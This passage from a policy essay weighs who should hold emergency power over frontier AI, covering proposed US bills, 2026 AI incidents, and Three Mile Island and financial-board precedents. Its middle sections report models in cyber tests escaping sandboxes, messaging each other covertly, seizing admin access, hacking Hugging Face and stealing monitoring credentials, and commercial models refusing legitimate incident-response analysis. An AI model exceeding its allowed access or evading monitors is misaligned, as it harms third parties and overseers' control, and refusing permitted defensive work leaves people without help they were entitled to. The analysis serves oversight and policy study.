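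| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a size threshold | Nothing takes effect until the judge rules | Higher courts |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials named in the statute | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | A court, then higher courts |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No limit | EU courts |

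Only the European power is law, as the American bills were all still proposals in early December. The House bills' prospects depend partly on the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune have been negotiating their own bill. In September, Semafor called the Senate bill the only viable option before 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the negotiators have offered.

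### An official who does nothing

All the limits described so far restrain an official who acts too readily, but they don't address failure to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the department must review the report but has no duty to do more. The Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, and nobody can require the Secretary to decide by any deadline or even to give an explanation. If a model's developer is friendly with the president, the Secretary can take no action on the report or let an existing order lapse. The company will not complain, and the people at risk will probably not know.

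State attorneys general could notice, since they can opt in to receive the reports. They can sue a company that fails to file one or breaks the bill's other transparency rules, but they cannot order a model shut down. Requiring a signed decision within hours that the public can later read, as suggested for a board's duty officer, would help here too.

The official who reads the reports would also be weak. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints and could presumably dismiss. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order but can ignore the advice. The bill provides no money for the new office, and the fees developers pay are meant to cover only the cost of registering them. An office without engineers on call would have to rely on the company's account of what its model was doing. ARI would give government examiners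 dedicated funding and special hiring authority, and would have them immediately report any imminent danger that existing standards did not cover.

The Secretary's emergency power covers companies that outside auditors would not. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private auditor that must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years, whereas the emergency power extends to anyone who has trained a model with enough computing power. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore build a dangerous model without an auditor, and the Secretary might not learn of the danger in order to use the power to stop it.

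Emergency orders also bind the wrong people in some cases. They restrict a developer's own use or release of a model, and bind outsiders only if they knowingly act with the developer. If an agent has copied itself to rented servers, the order does not bind the cloud company that owns them, because the company is not acting with the developer. It also does not bind a thief running stolen weights, who did not train the model and so is not a developer. These cases include some of the fastest emergencies, and the government would need some other power to handle them, such as a warrant or a court order against the cloud company.

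### The exclusivity clause

A time limit is worth little if officials can avoid it by using another law. Section 8 would therefore be "the exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute would authorise such an order unless it expressly referred to Section 8. If an official used another route, the order would be unenforceable and the company could sue immediately. A president who did so would be acting against the will of Congress, as Truman was when he lost the steel seizure case.

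Whether the clause would block an export-control order like the one of June 2026 depends on the reason for the order. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so an order would not be exempt just because it only required a licence for foreign users. If officials acted because attackers might use the model to cause a catastrophe, the clause would apply whichever statute they cited. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, limits the clause to orders on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Officials could still issue the same order under the export rules, without Section 8's deadlines or hearing, to keep a valuable technology from a rival country or because of a danger that fell short of $1 billion in damage.

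The perverse result is that an official with evidence of a looming catastrophe must follow the strict procedure, while an official with a weaker reason may be free to use a looser one. A company could argue that the weaker reason was a pretext. It would not have to prove that catastrophic risk was the only motive, because the clause covers actions that rest on it "in substantial part". But a pretext is hard to prove when the government does not publish its reasons.

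Anthropic's draft has a different gap. Bot Mutiny reports that it would bar any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The ban seems to apply whatever an official's reason, but it may not cover a licence requirement for foreign users, like the one in June, because that is arguably not a suspension.

Congress could close both gaps by covering every federal order that in effect limits a frontier model because of what the model can do. It would then have to provide a lawful way to stop dangers below the catastrophic threshold, such as an agent about to do $200 million of damage. A lower threshold for very short orders would probably be enough.

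FISA's history suggests how a determined president would respond. The 1978 law was also supposed to be the exclusive means of conducting such surveillance, and it had a fast emergency procedure. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush still had the National Security Agency intercept some international communications without the court's approval. Officials said even the emergency route was too slow, because the Attorney General had to be satisfied in advance that an application would meet the legal standard. Government lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly authorised the programme when it authorised military force, and that the Constitution gave the president the power in any case.

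In 2008 Congress answered the first argument by providing that only a statute that expressly authorises surveillance can be an exception. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar precaution. No statute can settle the second argument, and a company that wanted to contest it would have to go to court, probably while its model was offline.

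## How fast AI incidents move and what delays the response

Officials who bypassed FISA's emergency procedure after September 11 said it was too slow. Supporters of executive action say the same about an AI board, and the AI incidents of 2026 are documented well enough to test that claim.

A response to an incident has five intervals:

1. **Detection** is the time until somebody notices that a system is doing harm or has escaped its limits.
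2. **Attribution** is the time it takes to find out whose system it is.
3. **Notification** is the time until the news reaches the people who can stop the system and the people it threatens.
4. **Decision** is the time someone with authority takes to choose a response.
5. **Execution** is the time until the response takes effect.

Moving authority from a board to the president can shorten only the time taken to decide. A legislature can shorten other delays, for example by giving companies a deadline to report incidents, but that helps a board as much as a president. The steps in a response can also overlap, since engineers may stop a system before they know whom it has harmed.

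### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives most of the dates, with times in UTC.

The first warning came more than six weeks before the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised them that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and rebuilt it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident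 and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The attackers first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers at 16:07 on July 11, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines. The intrusion ended on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

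OpenAI's staff finally began shutting the test down after an alert on July 19. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on July 21.

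| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents regain internet access, July 8, 00:06 | Alert, July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| Attribution | Alert, July 19 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | About a day |
| Notification | Link made, July 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | About a day |
| Decision | Alert, July 19, 12:03 | Staff begin to stop the test, 17:37 | At most 5.5 hours |
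| Execution | Staff begin to stop the test, July 19 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, July 25 | About 6 days |

The decision took at most five and a half hours of the 17-day response. Detection would look even slower if measured from May, although one team at OpenAI already knew about the problem by then. The people who later needed that information did not get it for nearly eight weeks.

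Even so, five and a half hours is a long time in an incident like this. At 14:43 on July 19, while staff were still investigating, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, and they later gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff were also slow to carry out the response, and on July 29 they shut down another version of the model that they had missed.

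### What a 24-hour vote would have added

If only an oversight board could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, and it needed 24 hours to vote, the effect would depend on when somebody called the board.

| The board starts when | The vote ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents on the internet, about May 26 | May 27 | 45 days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| The monitoring tool raises an alert, June 27 | June 28 | 13 days before |
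| OpenAI opens an incident, July 5 | July 6 | 5 days before |
| Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, July 11, 16:07 | July 12, 16:07 | Too late to prevent most of the intrusion |
| The last alert arrives, July 19, 12:03 | July 20, 12:03 | A week after the intrusion ended, and 18 hours after staff actually began the shutdown |

In May and June, even a board that needed a week's notice could have voted in time, but it might not have voted to stop the test. If the on-call staff had told the board on June 27 what they told their own company, the members might well have agreed with the staff.

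The fourth row supports the case for executive action. If somebody had noticed the intrusion the moment it began, a decision within an hour or two could have prevented most of the damage, but a 24-hour vote would have been too slow to do so. This problem was not apparent in July because detection was slow. As companies get better at noticing incidents, decision time will matter more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left just enough time for a 24-hour vote. But OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, and its monitors may do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before.

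In the last row, waiting for the vote would have left the agents inside OpenAI's own network, with administrator control, for another 18 hours. That could have done serious harm, even though Hugging Face was already safe.

A slow board could also have helped. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after opening the July 5 incident. If restarting had required approval from a board that needed a week's notice, the agents could not have attacked on July 11. The delay might only have postponed the attack, unless the board had asked what the agents had been doing on the server. Still, a board's delay is dangerous only if the system keeps running during it.

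All the main dates from late June onward fell on weekends: June 27, July 5, July 11 and July 19. A board is hard to assemble on a Sunday, and the people on call may not understand what they are seeing.

### Who had the authority to stop it

OpenAI owned the models and the computers and was running the test itself, so it didn't need permission from a president or a regulator to stop the test. On June 27 its staff had a warning and the means to act on it, but they quickly made the wrong decision.

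Why they let the test continue is still unclear. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, faults the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. In the report, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a system, isolating it and approving its return, which suggests that staff may not have known who could order a stop. Any such confusion was inside the company, so a new emergency power for the president would not have cleared it up.

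The government could not have stopped the agents on July 16 either, because it did not know whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. A president issuing a stop order that day would have had to guess which company to send it to, or shut down every laboratory's tests.

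A narrower order might have worked. The president or a board could have told every developer to search its records for signs of the attack. Anthropic later ran a search like this voluntarily, checking 141,006 test runs, and found its own incidents within two days. An order to search records disrupts developers much less than a shutdown order, so it requires less certainty about who is responsible.

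Hugging Face also had full authority over its own servers, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody combined the signals from several of its security tools or gave them a high enough priority. Accounts differ on how long the company then took to respond. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face's own announcement, published on a Thursday, says only that it detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

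### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face says it then did in hours what would usually take days.

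This supports part of the argument for override orders, since defenders lost time because they could not use the best models. But the companies' own safeguards blocked them, so an order overriding a board would not have helped. Access has to be arranged before an attack, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber-defenders only after the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, recommends that defenders test a fallback model in advance, because they will not have time to apply for an exception during an attack.

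### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a testing partner's computers were connected by mistake. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and identified the three incidents on July 24. It tried to notify the organisations on Monday, July 27, but had not reached one of them by July 30. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

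Detection took about three months, the decision to stop took less than a day, and notification took at least three days. Two models concluded that their targets were real, but only one then stopped its attack on its own.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. According to Willison, Google confirmed only months later that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. In each case, the developer was running the model and could have switched it off at any time had it known what the model was doing.

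The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had the same trouble after deliberately giving its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the institute quickly declared an incident and ended the tests. It moved fast because it was running the tests itself, and a government doesn't have that control when the dangerous system belongs to someone else.

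### Minutes, hours and days

One of Anthropic's incidents moved much faster than the others. Its model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, treating the registry as part of the test. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had downloaded and run it. No president or board could have reacted in that hour, because nobody in a position to tell them knew about it. Even a warning system as fast as CRITIC shortens only the time it takes to notify them.

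When harm comes this fast, people have to choose the response before the incident and let software carry it out. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls such responses circuit-breakers and compares them to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. They suit accidents, such as those caused by many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, because disconnecting the systems ends the danger. An AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt to a fixed response, so Gruetzemacher thinks people need to authorise increasingly severe measures in that case.

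Both companies have started to build ways to stop suspicious AI activity quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

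OpenAI's new rule reverses the burden of proof that its staff applied on June 27, and a simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the harm a real incident does per hour, and c the hourly cost of pausing a system that turns out to be harmless. If a pause prevents all the harm, it is worthwhile when

**p > c / (c + L)**

In the earlier invented example, a real incident does $10 million of damage an hour. If pausing an internal test costs $10,000 an hour in lost research time, a pause is worthwhile even if the chance that the alert is real is only 1 in 1,000. If pausing a public model costs $4 million an hour, the chance has to be at least 29%. Automatic stops are therefore easy to justify for internal tests, where all the laboratory incidents above began, and harder to justify for a model that hospitals and businesses are using.

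Circuit-breakers have weaknesses. People start to ignore alarms after seeing many false ones, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments. A capable agent might also disable the breaker, so the breaker has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

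Someone also has to choose the triggers, but this isn't urgent. A board could approve them at an ordinary meeting, with notice, evidence and a vote, and review them after each false alarm. For the fastest incidents, this would give the board more influence than an emergency vote could.

| Time until serious harm | Who can decide in time | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Software with triggers set in advance | The malicious package, which spread to 15 computers within about an hour |
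| Hours | A company's on-call staff, a board's duty officer, or a prepared official | The 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's systems |
| Days | A full board with emergency procedures, or a court | The three days between the agents' return to the internet and their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Weeks | A board with ordinary procedures | The warnings between late May and July 11 |

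The president's advantage over a board is greatest in the second row of the table, and it largely disappears if the board has a duty officer. The case for presidential action is stronger for drastic measures. The most severe responses Gruetzemacher describes include shutting down national networks and, in the worst case, cutting off power and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. An AI board would lack the standing to impose such harm on the whole country.

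Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting such measures too early. A system that has hidden copies of itself could start again as soon as the restrictions end, so someone must check that the threat has gone before an order lapses automatically. This is a problem for every proposal in which an emergency order expires by default.

### How ready governments are

The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, part of an AI governance programme at Arcadia Impact, tried to identify what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. It covered four kinds of threat: loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that helps a small group seize power. For each, the team aimed to collect eight scenarios that were as varied as possible, rather than the most likely ones. They then paired actions with targets, such as "contain" with "computing power", to list 65 capabilities.

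For every scenario, raters asked whether a capability applied, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 capabilities, so the results are best treated as hypotheses.

Existing institutions seemed able to improvise part of a response to a biological or cyber crisis, but they were less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Coordinating agencies and working with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios. But among actions that could stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions mattered in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

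If those results hold up, giving a president or a board the power to decide would fill one gap among many. But the study doesn't show how often legal authority is what's missing, because raters gave a single yes or no on whether a government could use a capability in time, and that answer covered legal power, staff, equipment and practice together.

Other planning for loss of control also concentrates on preparation. Gruetzemacher's survey of the field describes a 2025 framework from RAND, a research organisation, that emphasises organisational readiness and coordination, and a second RAND report on the institutions needed for response planning. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has published a more specific playbook. RAND has also examined last resorts such as shutting down the internet. Most of this work dates from 2025 or later. Gruetzemacher's own framework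 leaves out detection, which took longer than any other stage at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What would show that authority was missing

An incident would show that missing authority was the obstacle only if somebody noticed the danger in time, knew whose system was causing it, and asked for a stop, but the system's operators refused or could not be reached. Existing powers, such as a warrant or a court injunction, would also have to be too slow to prevent harm that a prompt order would have prevented. The incident would favour the president over a board only if the harm also came after the president could have acted but before the board's fastest procedure could have finished.

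None of the 2026 laboratory incidents meets these conditions, as far as the published accounts show. OpenAI and Anthropic each began to stop their tests on the day they recognised the problem. But the evidence is skewed, because the companies disclosed most of these incidents themselves, and a company that had refused a request to stop would be less likely to announce it. Halting a test also disrupts a company's business little, and a company might resist much harder if the dangerous system were its main product.

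Reporting rules could also miss some cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally.

Companies' internal records would be better evidence than their announcements. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Those records may show whether anybody asked to stop the test in May or June. If an employee did ask and a manager refused, an outside authority with the power to order a stop could have prevented the attack, provided the employee could have reached it.

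## How quickly boards have acted in past emergencies

No AI oversight board had the power to act in the incidents of 2026, so those incidents are not evidence of how quickly one would act. Boards in other fields have faced emergencies, and the best evidence that they are too slow is how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member body that regulates US commercial reactors, responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

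### Three Mile Island

Early on Wednesday, March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island began losing cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, and much of it overheated before the operators understood the problem. Staff from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) arrived within hours, but the official inquiry's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the agency took about two days to understand how serious the accident was. On Thursday morning the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a House subcommittee that perhaps 1% of the fuel was damaged, but by that afternoon his staff suspected the damage was far worse.

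The commissioners' hardest day was Friday, March 30, when they had to advise Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, on whether to evacuate the area. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored, makes it possible to follow the day almost hour by hour:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:10 a.m. | Operators open a valve to relieve pressure, which releases radioactive gas. They do not make their plans clear to the state or the NRC. |
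| About 8:00 | A helicopter measures 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour directly above the plant's exhaust stack. |
| About 9:00 | The figure reaches NRC staff in Bethesda, Maryland, and senior officials take it for a reading outside the plant. |
| About 9:15 | An NRC staff member advises the state to evacuate people downwind. |
| About 9:30 | The commissioners meet in Washington and talk to the staff by speakerphone. |
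| About 10:15 | Hendrie advises Thornburgh to keep people who live within five miles downwind indoors. |
| Shortly before noon | Hendrie and Thornburgh agree that pregnant women and small children should leave. |
| 12:30 p.m. | Thornburgh announces this advice for the area within five miles. |
| 12:40 | A senior NRC engineer urges a wider evacuation. The commissioners decide to wait. |
| About 2:00 | Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor safety office, reaches the plant. |

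The staff's mistake at 9:15 came partly from a coincidence. They wrongly believed that the plant was about to vent gas continuously, and one of them had just estimated this would produce 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level at the north gate. When senior officials heard that somebody had measured exactly that number, they agreed to recommend an evacuation without checking with their colleagues at the plant. Denton tried to reach the commissioners first, could not, and had the staff member call with the recommendation anyway. The state's measurement outside the plant was 1.5 millirems an hour and falling.

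Denton later testified that he gave no weight to the hardship an evacuation might cause. He considered the harm of waiting but not the harm of acting too soon, while Thornburgh considered both. Thornburgh knew that moving hospital patients, elderly people and frightened drivers could kill some of them, and he had never heard of the man who made the recommendation, so he telephoned Hendrie to ask whether the man spoke for the NRC.

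Hendrie did not know why his staff had made the recommendation. The commissioners could not reach their own people at the plant, and he compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". His advice to keep people indoors replaced the staff's recommendation, but the commissioners had not formally voted on it. They also agreed informally on the later advice about pregnant women, more than two hours after they first met.

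Those two hours are the main evidence against the commission. If the radiation had been as strong outside the plant as the staff believed, people downwind would have received a harmful dose while the commissioners talked. The confusion also did harm. After the staff's call, a county official said on the radio that an evacuation might be necessary, and telephone traffic around Harrisburg, the state capital, rose to about six times its normal level. About 3,500 pregnant women and small children followed the governor's advice to leave, but some 144,000 people within fifteen miles of the plant left home at some point during the crisis. The Kemeny Commission found that the commissioners' role was ill-defined, that they had no apparent procedure for settling disagreements over staff recommendations, and that they were preoccupied with matters such as drafting a press release.

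The same day also provides evidence against hurrying, because the fastest decision, which took the staff about fifteen minutes, was wrong. The commissioners were delayed by waiting for facts, not by voting, since they did not hold a vote. One person in charge would have had to wait for the same facts or guess. At 12:40 the engineer Roger Mattson told them that the reactor was in a condition nobody had ever analysed, and that "we ought to be moving people". They waited for a report from Denton, who found the reactor stable and much less of an immediate threat than he had feared that morning.

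Over the weekend the commissioners nearly made the opposite mistake, acting on a false warning. Some NRC officials calculated that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would soon contain enough oxygen to explode. They ignored correct information from an employee of the reactor's manufacturer and from some of their own staff, and the commissioners began to draft new evacuation advice. On Sunday, national laboratories and two other reactor manufacturers told the NRC that the oxygen could not form. If the commissioners had acted on Saturday's warning, people would have evacuated unnecessarily.

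Hendrie also thought there was time to decide. He told a White House meeting on Friday that officials would probably have six to twelve hours' warning of a major release, and that an evacuation might then have to cover as many as 100,000 people. A two-hour discussion would have fit within that warning period, but the evacuation might not have, because hospital administrators estimated they needed much more time than the NRC expected to give them.

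Executives were no more consistent than the commissioners. President Jimmy Carter told Hendrie on Friday morning that if the NRC was in doubt about evacuating, it would be good to err on the side of safety. Immediately afterwards he telephoned Governor Thornburgh and agreed with his decision not to order an evacuation. Carter helped most by sending Denton to the plant as his personal representative and having a direct telephone system installed, neither of which required power over the NRC's decisions. According to the Kemeny Commission, communications did not improve until Denton was at the plant with that White House line.

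### How one commissioner came to act for five

The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a fact sheet on Carter's proposed remedy, concluded that a committee should not manage the response to a nuclear emergency because it could not decide promptly or communicate clearly enough by majority vote. The law had made this worse by giving every commissioner equal authority and preventing the commission from delegating its emergency powers, even to its own chairman. In a crisis, the staff therefore had to take direction from all five commissioners, and nobody could answer a governor's question on the commission's behalf.

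The official inquiry had recommended abolishing the commission and appointing a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter instead kept the commission but changed how it worked in a crisis. *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* gives the chairman all the commission's powers over an emergency at a particular facility it regulates. The chairman can declare the emergency, issue orders, advise governors and the public, and coordinate the response. The chairman can also delegate these powers to another commissioner or to the staff.

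The other commissioners approve general policy and advance plans by vote, and the chairman must follow their guidelines. During the emergency the chairman must keep them informed as far as conditions allow, and afterwards must give them a full report. Employees who think a critical safety problem is not getting proper attention may go directly to any commissioner. This matters because some staff correctly disagreed with their superiors on the weekend of the hydrogen bubble.

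Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an AI board could make plans by vote and let one person give orders in an emergency, but the plan that gives the NRC's chairman emergency powers limits them only weakly. It does not define an emergency, so the chairman decides when one starts and effectively when it ends. The chairman's orders remain in force even if the other members fail to ratify them, and the plan gives those members no vote to end the emergency. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, members of Congress questioned whether the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, could use these powers at all, since the NRC did not regulate the damaged plant.

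Congress later added reporting duties. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* (2014), a chairman who starts to use the emergency powers has one day to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees and explain why. The chairman must then report to the committees at least weekly, and tell them within a day of giving up the powers. These rules make it hard to use the powers secretly, but they do not stop a chairman from making a bad decision and reporting it.

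The president also chooses the chairman, according to the NRC's *Subpart B—Headquarters*, so giving the chairman the board's emergency powers gives them to the member the president picked. The SEC's duty officer rule avoids this by rotating the job among the other commissioners. An AI board that followed the NRC's example could let its members elect their own emergency head, though a president who can dismiss members could still pressure whoever they chose.

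The plan would have helped with only part of the problem on March 30, 1979. Thornburgh would have known that Hendrie spoke for the NRC, and Denton would not have had to look for five people before acting. But Hendrie would still have lacked accurate readings from the plant. If he had already delegated his powers to the staff, the mistaken advice at 9:15 would have carried the commission's full authority. The White House called it too speculative to say whether the plan would have prevented the accident.

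### Financial boards that decided in hours or days

Financial regulators provide the best examples of boards acting quickly. In each case below, several people had to agree on what to do before customers withdrew all their money from a bank or before markets reopened.

| Emergency | Time taken | Who had to agree | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, March 2023 | Just over two days after the bank closed | Two-thirds of the boards of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve, then the Treasury secretary after consulting the president | The "systemic risk" exception in US deposit insurance law |
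| Banco Popular, June 2017 | One night | The EU's Single Resolution Board, then the European Commission | The EU's regulation on failing banks |
| Emergency lending in the pandemic, March 2020 | Days | Five Federal Reserve governors, with the Treasury secretary's approval | Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act |

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, March 9, 2023, and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, normally guaranteed only $250,000 per depositor for each type of account, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC feared that businesses would pull their deposits from other banks on Monday. The Federal Reserve and FDIC boards voted unanimously to recommend an exception, Treasury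 Secretary Janet Yellen approved it, and on Sunday evening the three agencies announced that depositors could have all their money the next morning.

Like Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, this law did not let the executive act until a board had recommended it. It also required a two-thirds majority on each of two boards, and they still finished in a weekend. A supporter of presidential power could reply that the Treasury was involved throughout and that unanimous votes under such pressure may not reflect much independent thought. That is possible, but the boards' members were free to vote no, and the Treasury needed their votes.

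The Federal Reserve was much slower before the bank collapsed. Its April 2023 review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not acted forcefully enough to make it fix them. OpenAI's early warnings in 2026 followed a similar pattern. A board that decides well over a weekend can still be partly to blame for the emergency.

The Banco Popular case was faster still. On June 6, 2017, the Spanish bank was running out of cash, and its directors told the European Central Bank that it was likely to fail. The central bank agreed that evening. Overnight, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, decided to sell Banco Popular to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for one euro. The European Commission approved the sale at about 6:30 the next morning, and branches opened as usual.

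The Single Resolution Board's voting rules helped it act quickly. Its executive session includes the national authorities concerned and tries to reach a consensus, but if that fails, the chair and full-time members can decide by simple majority. This lets everyone be heard without letting one member delay an urgent decision.

The EU's 2017 decision to force the sale of Banco Popular rested on uncertain figures. The accounting firm Deloitte had less than two weeks to value the bank, and its estimates ranged from €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. The decision was also nearly impossible to reverse. It wiped out the bank's shareholders and the holders of its riskier bonds, some of whom sued. The EU's General Court first ruled on their main claims five years later, in June 2022, and dismissed them. If an AI company's board released a blocked model, that would be just as hard to reverse.

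In March 2020, as the pandemic froze financial markets, the Federal Reserve announced several emergency lending programmes, including two on March 17 and a third on March 18. Each needed five votes, and the board had only five governors at the time, so one opponent could have stopped any of them.

One missing governor need not have stopped the Federal Reserve Board, because a fallback rule lets as few as two governors approve a loan. Congress passed the rule in 2002 because only one governor was in Washington during the September 11, 2001 attacks. The available governors must all find that the loan is necessary to prevent serious harm, that they have tried every available means to contact the others, and that the loan cannot wait until they succeed. The board can demand repayment at any time. A governor who can be reached and objects can still block the loan, so the rule removes delay caused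 by absence but not by disagreement. A similar rule would suit an AI board, since some members would probably be asleep or on a plane during an attack on a Sunday night.

### Emergency orders at the SEC

The SEC can act faster than any of these boards when its duty officer suspends trading in a company's shares. A suspension lasts at most ten business days. In a wider market emergency, the commissioners can change or suspend trading rules for up to ten business days. They can extend the order if they find that the emergency continues, up to thirty calendar days in total.

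A court had to enforce these time limits. In the 1970s the SEC kept Canadian Javelin's shares off the market for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day suspensions. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not issue repeated suspensions based on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act's ban on repeated provisional orders addresses the same practice.

The SEC's 2008 ban on short selling is a clear example of a fast board making a mistake. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if the price falls before buying them back. On September 18, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC banned short sales of 799 financial companies' shares, starting the next day. It had to amend the order within days because the ban interfered with dealers who routinely sell short in their work. Stock exchanges then added more companies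 to the list, including General Motors.

The ban expired on October 8. *Market Declines* (Battalio, Mehran and Schultz, 2012), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that financial companies' share prices fell markedly during the ban and stabilised after it ended. Prices might have fallen further without the ban, but there is little sign that it worked, and it made trading more expensive. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said that December that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits and that the commission would not do it again.

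Cox also said that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had pressed the SEC to act at once. This weakens the case for boards in one way, because officials can push a board that is able to act overnight into doing so. A vote is little protection if members have hours to decide and the Treasury secretary is telling them that banks will collapse. But the time limit contained the mistake, because the ban ended in less than three weeks and the SEC would have needed a new legal basis to keep it.

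### Why some boards were fast

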